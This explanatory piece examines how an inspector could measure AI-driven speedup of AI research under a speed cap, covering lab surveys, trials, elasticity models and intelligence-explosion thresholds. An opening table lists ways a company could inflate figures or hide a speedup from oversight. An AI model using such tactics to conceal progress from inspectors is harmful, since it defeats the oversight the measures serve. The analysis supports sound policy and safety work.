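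A company that wants to impress investors has a reason to inflate these figures, but under a speed cap it would have a reason to understate them. The table shows how it could do either.

| Figure | How to inflate it | How to hide a speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Number of experiments | Split one experiment into several, or count repeat runs | Launch many experiments as one job |
| Size of experiments | Count chips that a run reserved but did not use | Leave out rented chips |
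| Success rate | Test only safe ideas, or count tiny gains | Record a success only when a new model ships |
| Time from idea to result | Start the clock when the code is ready, or leave out slow projects | Start the clock when someone first mentions the idea |
| Merged code | Write longer code, or include generated files | Merge rarely, in large batches |
| Agent hours | Run several agents on the same task | Move agents to faster chips |
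| Share that AI leads | Divide AI's work into more tasks | Have a person approve each step |

A laboratory has to define success before it runs the experiments. If it tests 200 useless ideas and accepts any result that chance would produce only 5% of the time, about ten will seem to work. Running more experiments therefore produces more apparent successes even if none of the ideas works. The laboratory should count a success only after a second run confirms it, and record the size of the gain.

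Suppose that before adopting AI, a laboratory ran 100 experiments a month and found ten confirmed improvements, each making training 1.5% more efficient. A year later, with AI, it runs 200 experiments a month, each half the size, and finds 16 improvements of 1% each. It runs twice as many experiments and finds 1.6 times as many improvements, but software progress is only about 1.07 times as fast, because the improvements together raise efficiency by about 17% a month instead of 16%.

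To give the multiplier, that figure must still be adjusted for ideas getting harder to find. Without AI, the laboratory might have found only eight improvements of 1.5% a month by then. In that case, AI has made software progress about 1.34 times as fast. A comparison with last year can therefore understate a speedup as well as exaggerate it.

A laboratory could estimate the missing figure by randomly choosing when each research team gets a new AI model. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers chose when to start using AI, so the most enthusiastic may have started first. Random dates would remove that problem, but the result would still be distorted if teams shared chips. Suppose the chips can run 100 experiments, and the team with the new model runs 60 of them, leaving 40 for an equally large team without it. The model then seems to make research 1.5 times as fast, even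 though the laboratory still runs only 100 experiments in total. Each team should therefore have a fixed share of the chips during the trial.

Such a trial would measure only what the new model adds to the old one. To estimate the total speedup from AI, the inspector would have to multiply together the gains from successive models, then by an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research before the first trial.

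## Estimating the speedup from surveys of researchers

The simplest way to find out how much AI speeds up researchers is to ask them, and this also takes the least staff time. A laboratory loses about 11 hours of work if 130 people each spend five minutes on a poll, but it might lose 640 hours if staff have to do 100 coding tasks without AI for a randomised trial. According to METR, surveys are also easy to run inside AI companies and can address some questions that would otherwise be intractable. They also cover models that a company uses internally but has not released, which outsiders cannot test.

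Laboratories have relied more on surveys as other evidence has run out. By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had passed the thresholds in most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability, so Anthropic could no longer use them to show that the model fell short of a human researcher. In the model's system card, a document on its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic wrote that its judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

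### What researchers have answered

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the AI Futures Project asked a handful of researchers from leading AI companies for the "current productivity multiplier on algorithmic progress due to AI assistance". The question was about a whole company's software progress, not the respondent's own output. The group first reported that four researchers had put the figure at about 1.1x to 1.2x. It later listed five answers: 1.05–1.1x, 1.15x, 1.2x, 1.3x and 2x. The lowest came from someone who no longer did such research.

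Anthropic got larger numbers when it asked its staff about their own productivity. In 2025, when Claude Opus 4 was its most capable model, 132 employees reported that they used Claude in about 60% of their work and that it made them about 1.5x as productive. Anthropic has also asked small groups about particular models before release. According to its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, none of seven researchers thought the model could do all the work of a junior researcher. One estimated a productivity gain of about 100%, or 2x.

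Anthropic asked 18 people, most of them among the company's 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, to estimate their gain from Claude Opus 4.5. Each first spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks and taking notes. The median estimate was 2x and the mean was 3.2x. Most of the group would rather have lost the new model than Claude Code, which means much of the gain came from the software around the model.

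For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 people, including staff from general research and infrastructure, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. Their estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.3x to 8x. The median was again 2x, but the mean fell to about 2.5x, probably because Anthropic had asked different people and not because the newer model helped less.

METR surveyed a much wider group between February and April 2026, and found the median speedup of 3x and gain in value of 1.4x to 2x mentioned earlier. Of the 349 people, 87 were software engineers, 71 were researchers, 129 were academics or PhD students and 48 were founders or managers. METR asked about value in three ways: how many months people would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's; how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire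 to replace them; and what fraction of the value they could have produced without AI. The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027.

The answers to the three questions don't fit together well. Someone who would have needed two months to match last month's work should also say they would have produced about half the value in one month, but the two answers differed noticeably. The number of copies should usually be larger than the number of months, since extra staff help less than faster staff, but METR did not clearly find this. Respondents may not have made the distinctions the questions required.

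The sample is also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR paid about 70% of the respondents an average of $200 each. METR looked more closely at the seven people who gave at least two value figures of 10x or more. Two had public work that METR could examine, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted the figures of two others and had too little information to judge two more. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected that the agents raised the quantity of output more than its value.

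The largest estimate is from April 2026, when Anthropic surveyed technical staff on their productivity with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI. It reported that "the geometric mean is on the order of 4×", with a wide spread. METR describes this as a Slack poll of 130 people. In a separate survey, one of 18 employees thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on the tools around it.

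These surveys are hard to compare because they use different averages. A geometric mean multiplies n answers together and takes the nth root, so very high answers affect it less than they affect an ordinary mean. If five people answer 1.3x, 2x, 2x, 2x and 8x, the median is 2x, the geometric mean is about 2.4x and the ordinary mean is about 3.1x. A commenter on Redwood Research's essay on Mythos divided 4x by the 2.52x for Opus 4.6 and concluded that Mythos was 59% better for productivity. But the 4x is a geometric mean and the 2.52x is an ordinary mean. The geometric mean for Opus 4.6 would be lower, which makes the gap between the two models wider. This doesn't account for the surveys having different respondents.

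### Did Mythos make staff four times as productive?

Greenblatt doubts the fourfold figure if it means a labour speedup. In his essay for Redwood Research, he argues that a true 4x labour speedup would bring the speedup of overall AI progress close to the 2x that Anthropic treats as a dramatic acceleration. With a true 4x, he would also expect AI to automate coding at AI companies in about 1.3 years instead of four. His own low-confidence guess was a labour speedup of about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. He thought well-informed Anthropic employees who had considered the matter carefully would also give estimates closer to 1.5x than 4x.

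He was mainly unhappy that nobody outside Anthropic could check the survey result. The company had not published the question or how long people spent answering it, yet the result was almost the only direct public evidence of how much an unreleased model was speeding up research. He asked Anthropic to give those details, or to say plainly that it had put little effort into the survey. He also wanted to know what figure its senior people believed.

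Anthropic took seriously the 4x uplift its staff reported and found it consistent with its own experience of the model, but put the speedup in overall progress below 2x. It estimated that reaching 2x would take about ten times the uplift staff reported, while Greenblatt thinks a labour speedup of about 5x would be enough.

Anthropic also had evidence from interviews. Its models had recently been improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the starting point. The company asked the people behind the gains it could identify, and they said the advances had come without significant help from the AI of the time. It also followed up several early claims that Mythos had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real but smaller or different from what people had first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had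 specified.

This supports Anthropic's view that impressions of a new model are often too generous. But interviews also depend on people's impressions, and researchers may underrate the model's help with ideas they consider their own. Anthropic could not publish the details of the advances, though it gave outside reviewers more detail. It also acknowledged that following up only positive claims introduces some bias, because nobody looked for contributions that staff had failed to credit to the model.

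Most of the disagreement may come from what respondents thought they were estimating. METR guesses that people in Anthropic's surveys estimate how long their current tasks would have taken without AI, including low-value ones they would otherwise have skipped. In METR's own survey, the gain in value was between about half and two thirds of the gain in speed. If the same were true at Anthropic, a 4x speedup would mean a gain in value of about 1.9x to 2.7x. This is a rough conversion between two different groups of people, and the result is still higher than Greenblatt's figure.

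The AI Futures Project had a similar problem in its survey. It concluded from answers to other questions that at least two respondents had not understood the difference between a labour speedup and faster progress overall, so it considered the speedup answers too high. Its published estimate for December 2024 was 1.05x, while the median answer was 1.2x, though part of the gap may come from different baselines. A reader worried that such a large correction, made after seeing the answers, could hide a real change, and asked whether the group could choose its correction in advance.

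People's estimates can also be wrong even when they understand the question. Surveys have generally given larger gains than field experiments, though METR notes that this comparison is not quite fair, because most of the experiments used AI from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys came later. The only study METR knows of that measured both perceived and actual speedup for the same people is its own trial from early 2025, in which developers felt faster with AI but were slower. In the 2026 survey, METR's employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR tentatively suggests that they lowered their answers because they knew about that trial. They may also have overcorrected, or do work that AI helps with less.

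### How the questions affected the answers

Anthropic relied mainly on the survey of 16 people on Opus 4.6 to argue that its AI could not fully automate AI research, and that the risk from such automation was therefore very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but concluded that the survey provided little evidence of it. METR relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any key field of research.

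The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so fifteen people who each saw a 1% chance would have given the same result as fifteen who each saw a 45% chance. METR suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely (less than 1%)", or letting people enter any percentage.

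The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's title included "ASL 4", Anthropic's name for its stricter set of safeguards, and the introduction told staff that their answers would help decide whether the model required them. The table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considers this a minor problem, but it recommends neutral wording, a larger sample and a clear account of how long each person had used the model. It especially doubts that people who have spent little time with a model can judge what it might do with better tools.

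Anthropic also followed up only with respondents whose answers implied more risk. Of the 16 respondents, 11 thought a drop-in replacement unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted the last five and reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It had a reason to check, because some of them had given other answers that didn't fit, such as very low estimates of their own speedup. But people may feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey, and Anthropic did not check the other 11 for the opposite mistake. METR had no reason to think there was strong pressure, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

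After these conversations, Anthropic wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected that one of the five had never answered the question directly, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

Anthropic also changed how it used the productivity estimates. For Opus 4.5, it decided in advance that the survey could not rule out the danger if the median was 3x or more, though it warned that this threshold was new and likely to change. It set no such threshold for Opus 4.6. When staff later reported about 4x for Mythos, the figure had no agreed consequence. Anthropic published only the geometric mean, so outsiders cannot tell whether the median reached 3x.

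### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

Surveys can also cover people's expectations about the future. In August 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of eight experts, who had either done technical AI research or forecast AI progress, and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

Both groups estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. METR defined progress by effective compute, which combines better methods with larger training runs. If a new model is trained with twice the compute of an old one, and its methods need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. The forecasters gave the probability that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start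 of 2024.

The median expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%. Both groups thought that physical compute was unlikely to accelerate much, and that improvements made after the main training run were the most likely to speed up.

METR then asked how the answers would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. Scores above human level on a set of day-long research tasks would have changed neither group's forecasts much, partly because many forecasters already expected AI to achieve them by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more doubtful.

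The experts and superforecasters disagreed more about the consequences. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and world energy use halving or doubling within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained. METR found from their written reasons that the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply human-level AI, while the superforecasters were split on this. It also found that the superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes.

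These forecasts compare the future pace with that of 2018 to 2024, so they would count an acceleration from more chips as well as one from AI assistance. They therefore do not estimate the research speedup multiplier. The groups were very small, METR says the experts did not represent the wider field, and some participants seem to have understood the definitions differently. METR later found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in a year, which suggests that the medians may have been too low, although the forecasters were not asked to predict one company's pace over one year.

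### Designing a better survey

Despite these problems, METR was optimistic in February 2026 that carefully chosen questions could help to estimate the speedup. Consider a poor one:

> How much more productive does AI make you?

A researcher at the invented laboratory, where AI makes coding 5x faster and labour 1.47x faster, could honestly answer 5x or 1.5x. She might be thinking of her best day that month. She doesn't know whether to compare herself with having no AI at all or with last year's model. An inspector could not tell which of these she meant from her answer. An improved version would take longer to complete:

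> Before you answer, please open your calendar and your log of AI sessions for Monday 9 to Friday 13 November 2026.
>
> 1. List the tasks that took most of your time that week. For each one, how many hours did you spend, including time instructing AI and checking its work? How many would you have spent without AI? Mark any task you would not have done without it.
>
> 2. Imagine you had no AI newer than January 2023 and had already had several months to adjust. How many working weeks would you have needed to produce work that your team valued as much as that week's?
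>
> 3. Now imagine that everyone at the laboratory was in the same position, with staff and chips unchanged. How many months would the laboratory have needed to improve its models as much as it did from July to September? How did you get from your answer to question 2 to this one?
>
> 4. For questions 2 and 3, what are the lowest and highest figures you find plausible?

The answers to question 1 give task speedups, and the marks show which tasks to leave out of comparisons with work from before AI. Question 2 is about the labour speedup and question 3 is about progress. An inspector should separately analyse the answers to question 3 from people whose explanations show that they allowed for compute. The AI Futures Project said it would have corrected its survey results less if it had asked for such reasoning.

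The survey should ask about a particular week because people can check their records for it. The inspector should choose the week at random after it has ended, so that nobody can change how they work in anticipation. The week may be unusual for any one person, but these differences should mostly average out across a large group.

An inspector can use logs to find impossible answers. Suppose a researcher says AI makes all her work 4x faster, but the log shows she used it only for tasks that would have taken half her week by hand. The other half would still take its usual time, so her labour speedup on the same work cannot exceed 2x. Her 4x probably describes only the tasks she did with AI. The inspector should check low answers against the logs too.

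The inspector can also ask what people would give up to keep AI. In METR's survey, the median respondent would have sacrificed 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence because an AI model had estimated the salaries, some people offered more than their whole salary, and employees don't receive most of the value of their work. METR suggests actually taking AI away from some respondents for a month, and asking how much employers would pay to keep it. A laboratory could ask its research managers how many extra researchers without AI they would accept in exchange for giving up their team's AI. This would give an estimate of the labour speedup in terms of extra staff.

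METR and Greenblatt disagree somewhat about whom to survey. METR recommends a larger sample and would prioritize managers or people who study productivity over individual researchers. Greenblatt cares less about an unbiased sample than about finding employees who understand the different meanings of a speedup and have thought about them. Anthropic has faced the same choice, since its heaviest users may do atypical work but people who rarely use a model cannot judge it well. A laboratory could ask a random sample of all its researchers questions 1 and 2, because these concern their own work, and ask a smaller panel of research managers and forecasters question 3.

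A larger sample would reduce chance error. Suppose about two thirds of answers fall within a factor of 1.8 of the typical one, roughly the spread in Anthropic's surveys. With 16 people, chance could make the geometric mean about a third too high or too low. With 130 people, it could be off by about a tenth. But if everyone overestimates their speedup by half, the mean will tend to be half too high however many people answer.

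To correct for this, a laboratory could ask the participants in a randomised trial to estimate their own speedup, and compare their estimates with the measured speedup. If people who feel 3x faster turn out to be 2x faster, the inspector could reduce survey answers by a third. The laboratory should set the correction before each survey, to avoid adjusting the result after seeing it, and repeat the trial from time to time because people may get better at judging how much AI speeds them up.

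The survey should go to the same people every quarter, with the same questions, so that changes in the answers are less likely to come from changes in the respondents. Respondents could also forecast their answers for the next round, and the inspector could compare those forecasts with what they later report. METR wants to repeat its survey with the same participants for this reason. It also found that many people tired of the survey before the end, so a quarterly version should be short.

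Under a speed cap, employees would know that high answers could slow their own company down, which would give them a stronger reason to answer low than respondents to the Opus 4.6 survey had. An outside body should therefore run the survey and keep individual answers from managers. A reader of Redwood Research's blog suggested that outsiders could also write the questions, since laboratories may not know exactly what to ask. The outside body would need the right to publish the results without the laboratory's permission. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report, Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing from the review.

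## Turning faster work into faster AI progress

AI makes the researchers at the invented laboratory work 1.47 times as fast, but the laboratory's models do not improve 1.47 times as fast. A speed cap limits the rate of progress, so an inspector has to work out how much the faster work speeds up progress.

### Why progress speeds up less than labour

Experiments take computing time as well as people's time. Suppose one round of research takes ten days, with four days of people's work and six days of waiting for the experiment to run. If AI makes people twice as fast, the round takes eight days, a speedup of 1.25x. Even if people's work took no time, the round would still take six days, so the speedup could never exceed 1.67x. Researchers can work on other projects while they wait, but those projects also need chips, and making researchers faster doesn't increase the number of chips.

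Many ideas also have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so extra agents often add little.

Larger training runs also contribute to progress, and AI assistance barely affects their growth. If half of a laboratory's progress comes from larger training runs and half from software, doubling the speed of its software progress makes overall progress only 1.5x as fast.

A simple rule combines these effects:

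progress speedup = (labour speedup)^e

The exponent e measures how strongly progress responds to faster work. If e is 1, researchers who work twice as fast make progress twice as fast. If e is 0, working faster doesn't speed up progress at all. If e is 0.4, working twice as fast speeds up progress by 2^0.4, or 1.32x, and working four times as fast speeds it up by 1.74x. Economists call e an elasticity, because a 1% increase in labour speed raises progress by about e%.

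The value of e is higher for software progress than for overall progress, because overall progress also includes gains from compute growth. An inspector should check which kind of progress a published figure covers.

### How much labour gives 2x?

People who agree on how much AI helps researchers can still disagree about whether a laboratory is close to 2x if they use different values of e. Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research compares three estimates of the labour speedup that would double overall progress.

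| Estimate | Labour speedup needed for 2x | Implied e | Overall progress at 4x labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's own | About 5x | 0.43 | About 1.8x |
| AI Futures Project's model, as he understands it | About 8x | 0.33 | About 1.6x |
| Anthropic's statement, as he reads it | About 40x | 0.19 | About 1.3x |

Greenblatt's figure comes from a formula for the speed of software progress, which multiplies the labour speedup to the power of 0.55 by the increase in experiment compute to the power of 0.45. The exponents add up to 1, so a laboratory with researchers ten times as fast and ten times the compute would make software progress ten times as fast. He assumes that software accounts for two thirds of overall progress. Overall progress is therefore twice as fast when software progress is 2.5x as fast, which requires a labour speedup of 5.3x if compute does not change.

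The 8x figure comes second-hand from Greenblatt, who describes it as his understanding of the AI Futures Project's timelines model. In the group's older forecast, making researchers 30 times faster sped up software progress about sevenfold, which implies an e of 0.57 for software. That is close to Greenblatt's 0.55, so the higher requirement probably comes from later changes to the model or a different assumption about compute growth.

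The 40x figure is inferred from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which says that reaching 2x overall would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". Staff had reported an uplift of about 4x. The card also says that this uplift gives an overall multiplier below 2x, which requires only that e be below 0.5. Greenblatt agrees that the multiplier is below 2x, but he objects to the 40x because on his formula it would make overall progress about 5.4x as fast.

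The two positions may be closer than they look, because the 4x may not be a labour speedup. If staff were thinking of their coding, and coding took half their time before AI, then making it 40 times faster would make their labour less than twice as fast. Greenblatt's formula would then also put overall progress well below 2x. He accepts that the 40x could be reasonable as a future survey answer.

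His own figure is also very uncertain. He finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would mean that 2x requires a labour speedup of about 21x or 3.7x respectively. In his formula, a 40x labour speedup corresponds to an exponent of about 0.25, just below that range.

In August, Anthropic reportedly put its overall speedup just below 2x in its confidential risk report. With an e of 0.19, that would require a labour speedup of nearly 40x, about ten times what staff had reported four months earlier. More likely, Anthropic had changed how it converts labour speedup into overall speedup, or was relying on other evidence.

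Treating e as constant is a simplification. In Greenblatt's formula, e for overall progress rises from about 0.37 for very small speedups to 0.42 at 5.3x, because compute growth accounts for a shrinking share of the total. If experiments are limited by compute, e instead falls as labour speeds up. Greenblatt trusts his formula only for changes of less than about 30x.

The value of e also differs between faster staff and more staff. Under the AI Futures Project's square-root rule, e is half as large for extra staff as for faster staff, so an inspector who used the faster-staff value for a laboratory's extra agents would overstate its progress.

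### The invented laboratory's result

The laboratory has a labour speedup of 1.47x. With an e of 0.4 for software, its software progress is 1.47^0.4, or about 1.17x as fast as it would be without AI. If half of its normal progress comes from compute growth, its overall progress is 0.5 × 1.17 + 0.5, or about 1.08x as fast. A year of work with AI brings about 13 months of progress at the pace without AI.

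The value of 0.4 is towards the cautious end of Greenblatt's range. The assumption that half of progress comes from compute lies between published estimates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that better software cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, while training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, compute growth accounts for 56% to 59% of progress. The paper also lists a newer estimate of tenfold yearly software gains, which would reduce compute's share to about 40%. Greenblatt puts compute's share at one third.

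The result is more sensitive to e than to the time records. Values of e from 0.3 to 0.7 give overall progress of 1.06x to 1.15x, while varying the share of researchers' time spent coding before AI from 30% to 50% gives only 1.06x to 1.11x. An inspector who mistakenly used the 5x coding speedup as the labour speedup would get 1.45x, a much larger error than either of these uncertainties would cause.

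The laboratory is a long way from doubling its overall progress. To do that, it would have to triple its software progress, which would take a labour speedup of about 16x. Speeding up coding alone can make its researchers at most 1.67x as fast. AI would also have to take over most of the planning, analysis and other work, or the laboratory would have to learn much more from each experiment.

### Can labour make up for a shortage of compute?

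Experiments use most of laboratories' research and development compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs in 2024. As labour sped up, e would stay fairly high if researchers could use the extra thinking time to design better experiments, or to run smaller ones that predict the same result, but it would fall towards zero if every promising idea needed a large test.

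In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily labour and compute can replace each other in AI research. They used 27 company-years of spending data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. They measured how strongly the companies responded by using more compute per employee, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. A value above 1 means that labour and compute can readily replace each other, and a value below 1 means that progress needs both.

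The estimated elasticity was 2.58 when compute was measured as total research compute, and −0.10 when it was measured as the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. The model does not allow a negative value, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments. The estimates differ because the price of a unit of compute fell, while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages as the largest models kept growing.

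Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run constant, and they warn that it could make the estimate based on those experiments badly wrong. Their staff numbers include people who don't do research, and they had to estimate many of the wages. When they calculated compute prices differently, the 2.58 estimate fell to 0.89, below the dividing line.

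The table shows how different elasticities would affect software progress, using the same kind of formula as Whitfill and Wu. It assumes that labour and compute start out equally important, compute stays fixed and researchers don't duplicate one another's work.

| Elasticity of substitution | 1.47x labour | 4x labour | 100x labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (labour can barely replace compute) | 1.08x | 1.08x | 1.08x |
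| 0.5 | 1.19x | 1.6x | 1.98x |
| 1 (e stays at 0.5) | 1.21x | 2x | 10x |
| 2.58 (labour easily replaces compute) | 1.23x | 2.3x | About 35x |

The lower three rows hardly differ at the invented laboratory's labour speedup. The dispute about compute therefore has little effect on measurements of a small speedup, unless labour can barely replace compute at all, but it greatly affects forecasts of what happens once AI does most of the research.

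Better software may not remove the compute limit. If a new method halves the compute needed for training, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments of the same size. But it will probably also use the method to train a more capable model, and experiments at that model's scale will use as much compute as full-scale experiments did before. Chan and colleagues conclude that the evidence on compute is mixed, because small experiments may reveal little about very large models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales. Some software gains appear only as compute grows. One study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that software for the main training run improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale, but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

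Researchers' expectations also vary widely. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They imagined a company where 30 AI copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast. The company would have enough extra compute to run the copies, and its compute would keep growing at its recent rate. They estimated that overall AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast.

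If the company's 900-fold increase in labour counts as a 900x labour speedup, e is between 0.10 and 0.44. If 30 times the staff is equivalent to only about 5.5 times the speed, e is between 0.14 and 0.59. All three figures in the dispute over Mythos fall within both ranges, so the interviews can't settle it.

The interviews are more useful for showing where extra labour would help. Small experiments are limited mainly by the time needed to write them, so faster coding would let a laboratory run many more. It would help less with large experiments, because researchers usually find most bugs at small scale first. Some methods also fail at small scale. One researcher gave the example of training with human feedback, which might not improve GPT-2, an early language model, even though it worked on the much larger GPT-3 and GPT-4. Building tools around a model and fine-tuning it for particular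 tasks need little compute, so AI could speed up both considerably.

Interviewees disagreed about whether AI would choose better experiments. One thought that many people were already good at this and that noise in the results limited how much better anyone could get. Another thought a few experiments were worth far more than the rest and AI might find more of them. Forethought found its interviewees through existing contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

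A laboratory could estimate e more directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, possibly with AI agents in place of extra people. As an easier alternative, they propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

Suppose managers at the invented laboratory answer that software progress would be 1.2x as fast with twice the staff, 1.4x with twice the compute and 1.9x with both. The first answer implies an e of about 0.26 for extra staff, or about 0.53 for faster staff if doubling staff has the same effect as staff working 1.4x faster. If labour and compute worked independently, doubling both would give 1.2 × 1.4, or 1.68x. The managers' answer of 1.9x would suggest that each adds more when the other grows too, so e would fall if AI sped up labour alone.

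### The slow company argument

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the question from the opposite direction. They ask how much worse a laboratory would do with slower researchers. They imagine three companies with the same total compute:

- NormalCorp has 4,000 employees and a year to work.
- SlowCorp has 800 employees, none better than NormalCorp's median researcher, and a week to work.
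- AutomatedCorp has 200,000 employees, all of them world-class, and 50 years to work.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. He argues that if losing that much labour slows progress at least tenfold, gaining as much should speed it up by a similar factor. His best guess for AutomatedCorp is a 20x speedup. On this view, anyone who expects AI researchers to make little difference should explain why SlowCorp would do so badly.

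One possible explanation is that extra labour helps a company less the more it already has. Greenblatt and Lifland try to allow for this by cutting SlowCorp's staff only fivefold while increasing AutomatedCorp's fiftyfold. They also accept that people can get very little done in a week, and that losing the best researchers may hurt more than gaining many equally good ones would help. They suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks, or making AutomatedCorp's best researchers superhuman.

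The strongest objection is that limited compute could hold back progress even if researchers became much faster. Similarly, a farmer with 100 times more water would not grow much more wheat on the same land, though one with 100 times less would grow far less. Companies may already have balanced their spending between researchers and chips, so that cutting either would do more harm than adding to it would do good. With an elasticity of 0.5, as in the table above, making researchers 50 times faster would less than double the speed of software progress, while making them 50 times slower would slow it about 25-fold.

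Greenblatt doubts this matters much. He points out that the compute used in AI research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012, so there is no narrow range in which labour and compute happen to balance. He also imagines a species that thinks 50 times more slowly than people. Its members could make the same objection to having researchers as fast as ours, and they would be wrong if NormalCorp really is much better than SlowCorp.

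The history of growing compute is a fair challenge to anyone who is confident that progress is already close to its limit. But it doesn't show what would happen if labour grew 50-fold while compute stayed the same, because companies were adding both. Another limit, raised by a reader, is that some improvements, such as a better word processor, are hard to define, so people have to try the results.

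Greenblatt also accepts that a 20x speedup in software progress might fade quickly as ideas become harder to find, but he still expects at least three years' worth of overall AI progress in the first year. A speed cap has to deal with that first year whether or not the acceleration continues.

### Dividing research among many workers

Coordination, as well as compute, can limit what a very large AI workforce achieves. The economist Phil Trammell argues in a 2026 post for Epoch AI that standard models of an intelligence explosion leave out how well a laboratory can divide its research, coordinate it and combine the results. Millions of AI researchers might make little more progress than thousands if most of them had to wait for others' results.

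If some problems have to be solved in sequence, there is a maximum speed that no number of researchers can exceed. Many models already include duplicated effort, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls "stepping on toes", but in those models enough extra researchers can still make progress arbitrarily fast. Chan and colleagues cite Trammell's work as a reason to doubt models whose formulas economists have tested mainly on growth of a few per cent a year.

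A large number of agents is therefore weak evidence of fast progress. Agents that finish each step of a project sooner would speed up progress much more than extra agents would, as long as the experiments were short.

*Efficiency vs Capability* also distinguishes between making AI cheaper to run and enabling it to do more tasks. Because the tasks depend on one another, cheaper AI eventually stops speeding up research if people still have to do the rest. The speedup can go further if AI takes over more of those tasks. A laboratory whose agents become ten times cheaper may therefore speed up less than one whose agents learn to interpret experiments, even though the first would report much more agent activity. The paper's model leaves out limits on training and experiment compute, so it probably overstates both gains.

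### Does faster progress feed on itself?

A labour speedup can make progress faster without setting off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues define acceleration as self-sustaining when AI systems can keep speeding up progress without growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. Whether that happens depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to the next round of research.

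They measure the improvement in ECI points. Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 raises a model's score by around 6.5 points. They assume that an equal gain in software efficiency does the same, and that software progress has grown in line with research effort. On these figures, acceleration sustains itself only if each additional ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%.

They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was close to zero. If AI now made research four times as productive, as the Anthropic survey would suggest, each point would have raised productivity by about 9%. They think the survey figure is very likely too high. It also covers only labour, which is one part of research effort. If a 4x labour speedup raised total research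 effort by only 1.74x, as it would with an e of 0.4, each point would have raised research effort by only about 3.5%.

The gap between 9% and 15% depends on how fast software improves. With the tenfold yearly gain that Cunningham and colleagues also list, the 15% threshold would fall to about 7%. But a tenfold gain is hard to reconcile with the rest of the calculation, which would then predict a rise of about 24 or 25 ECI points a year. Epoch AI's best score rose by about 17 points a year between April 2024 and November 2025, close to what a threefold gain predicts.

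Other evidence could mean the threshold is higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing faster than software improves, each unit of effort achieves less, and AI would have to add more per point to sustain the acceleration.

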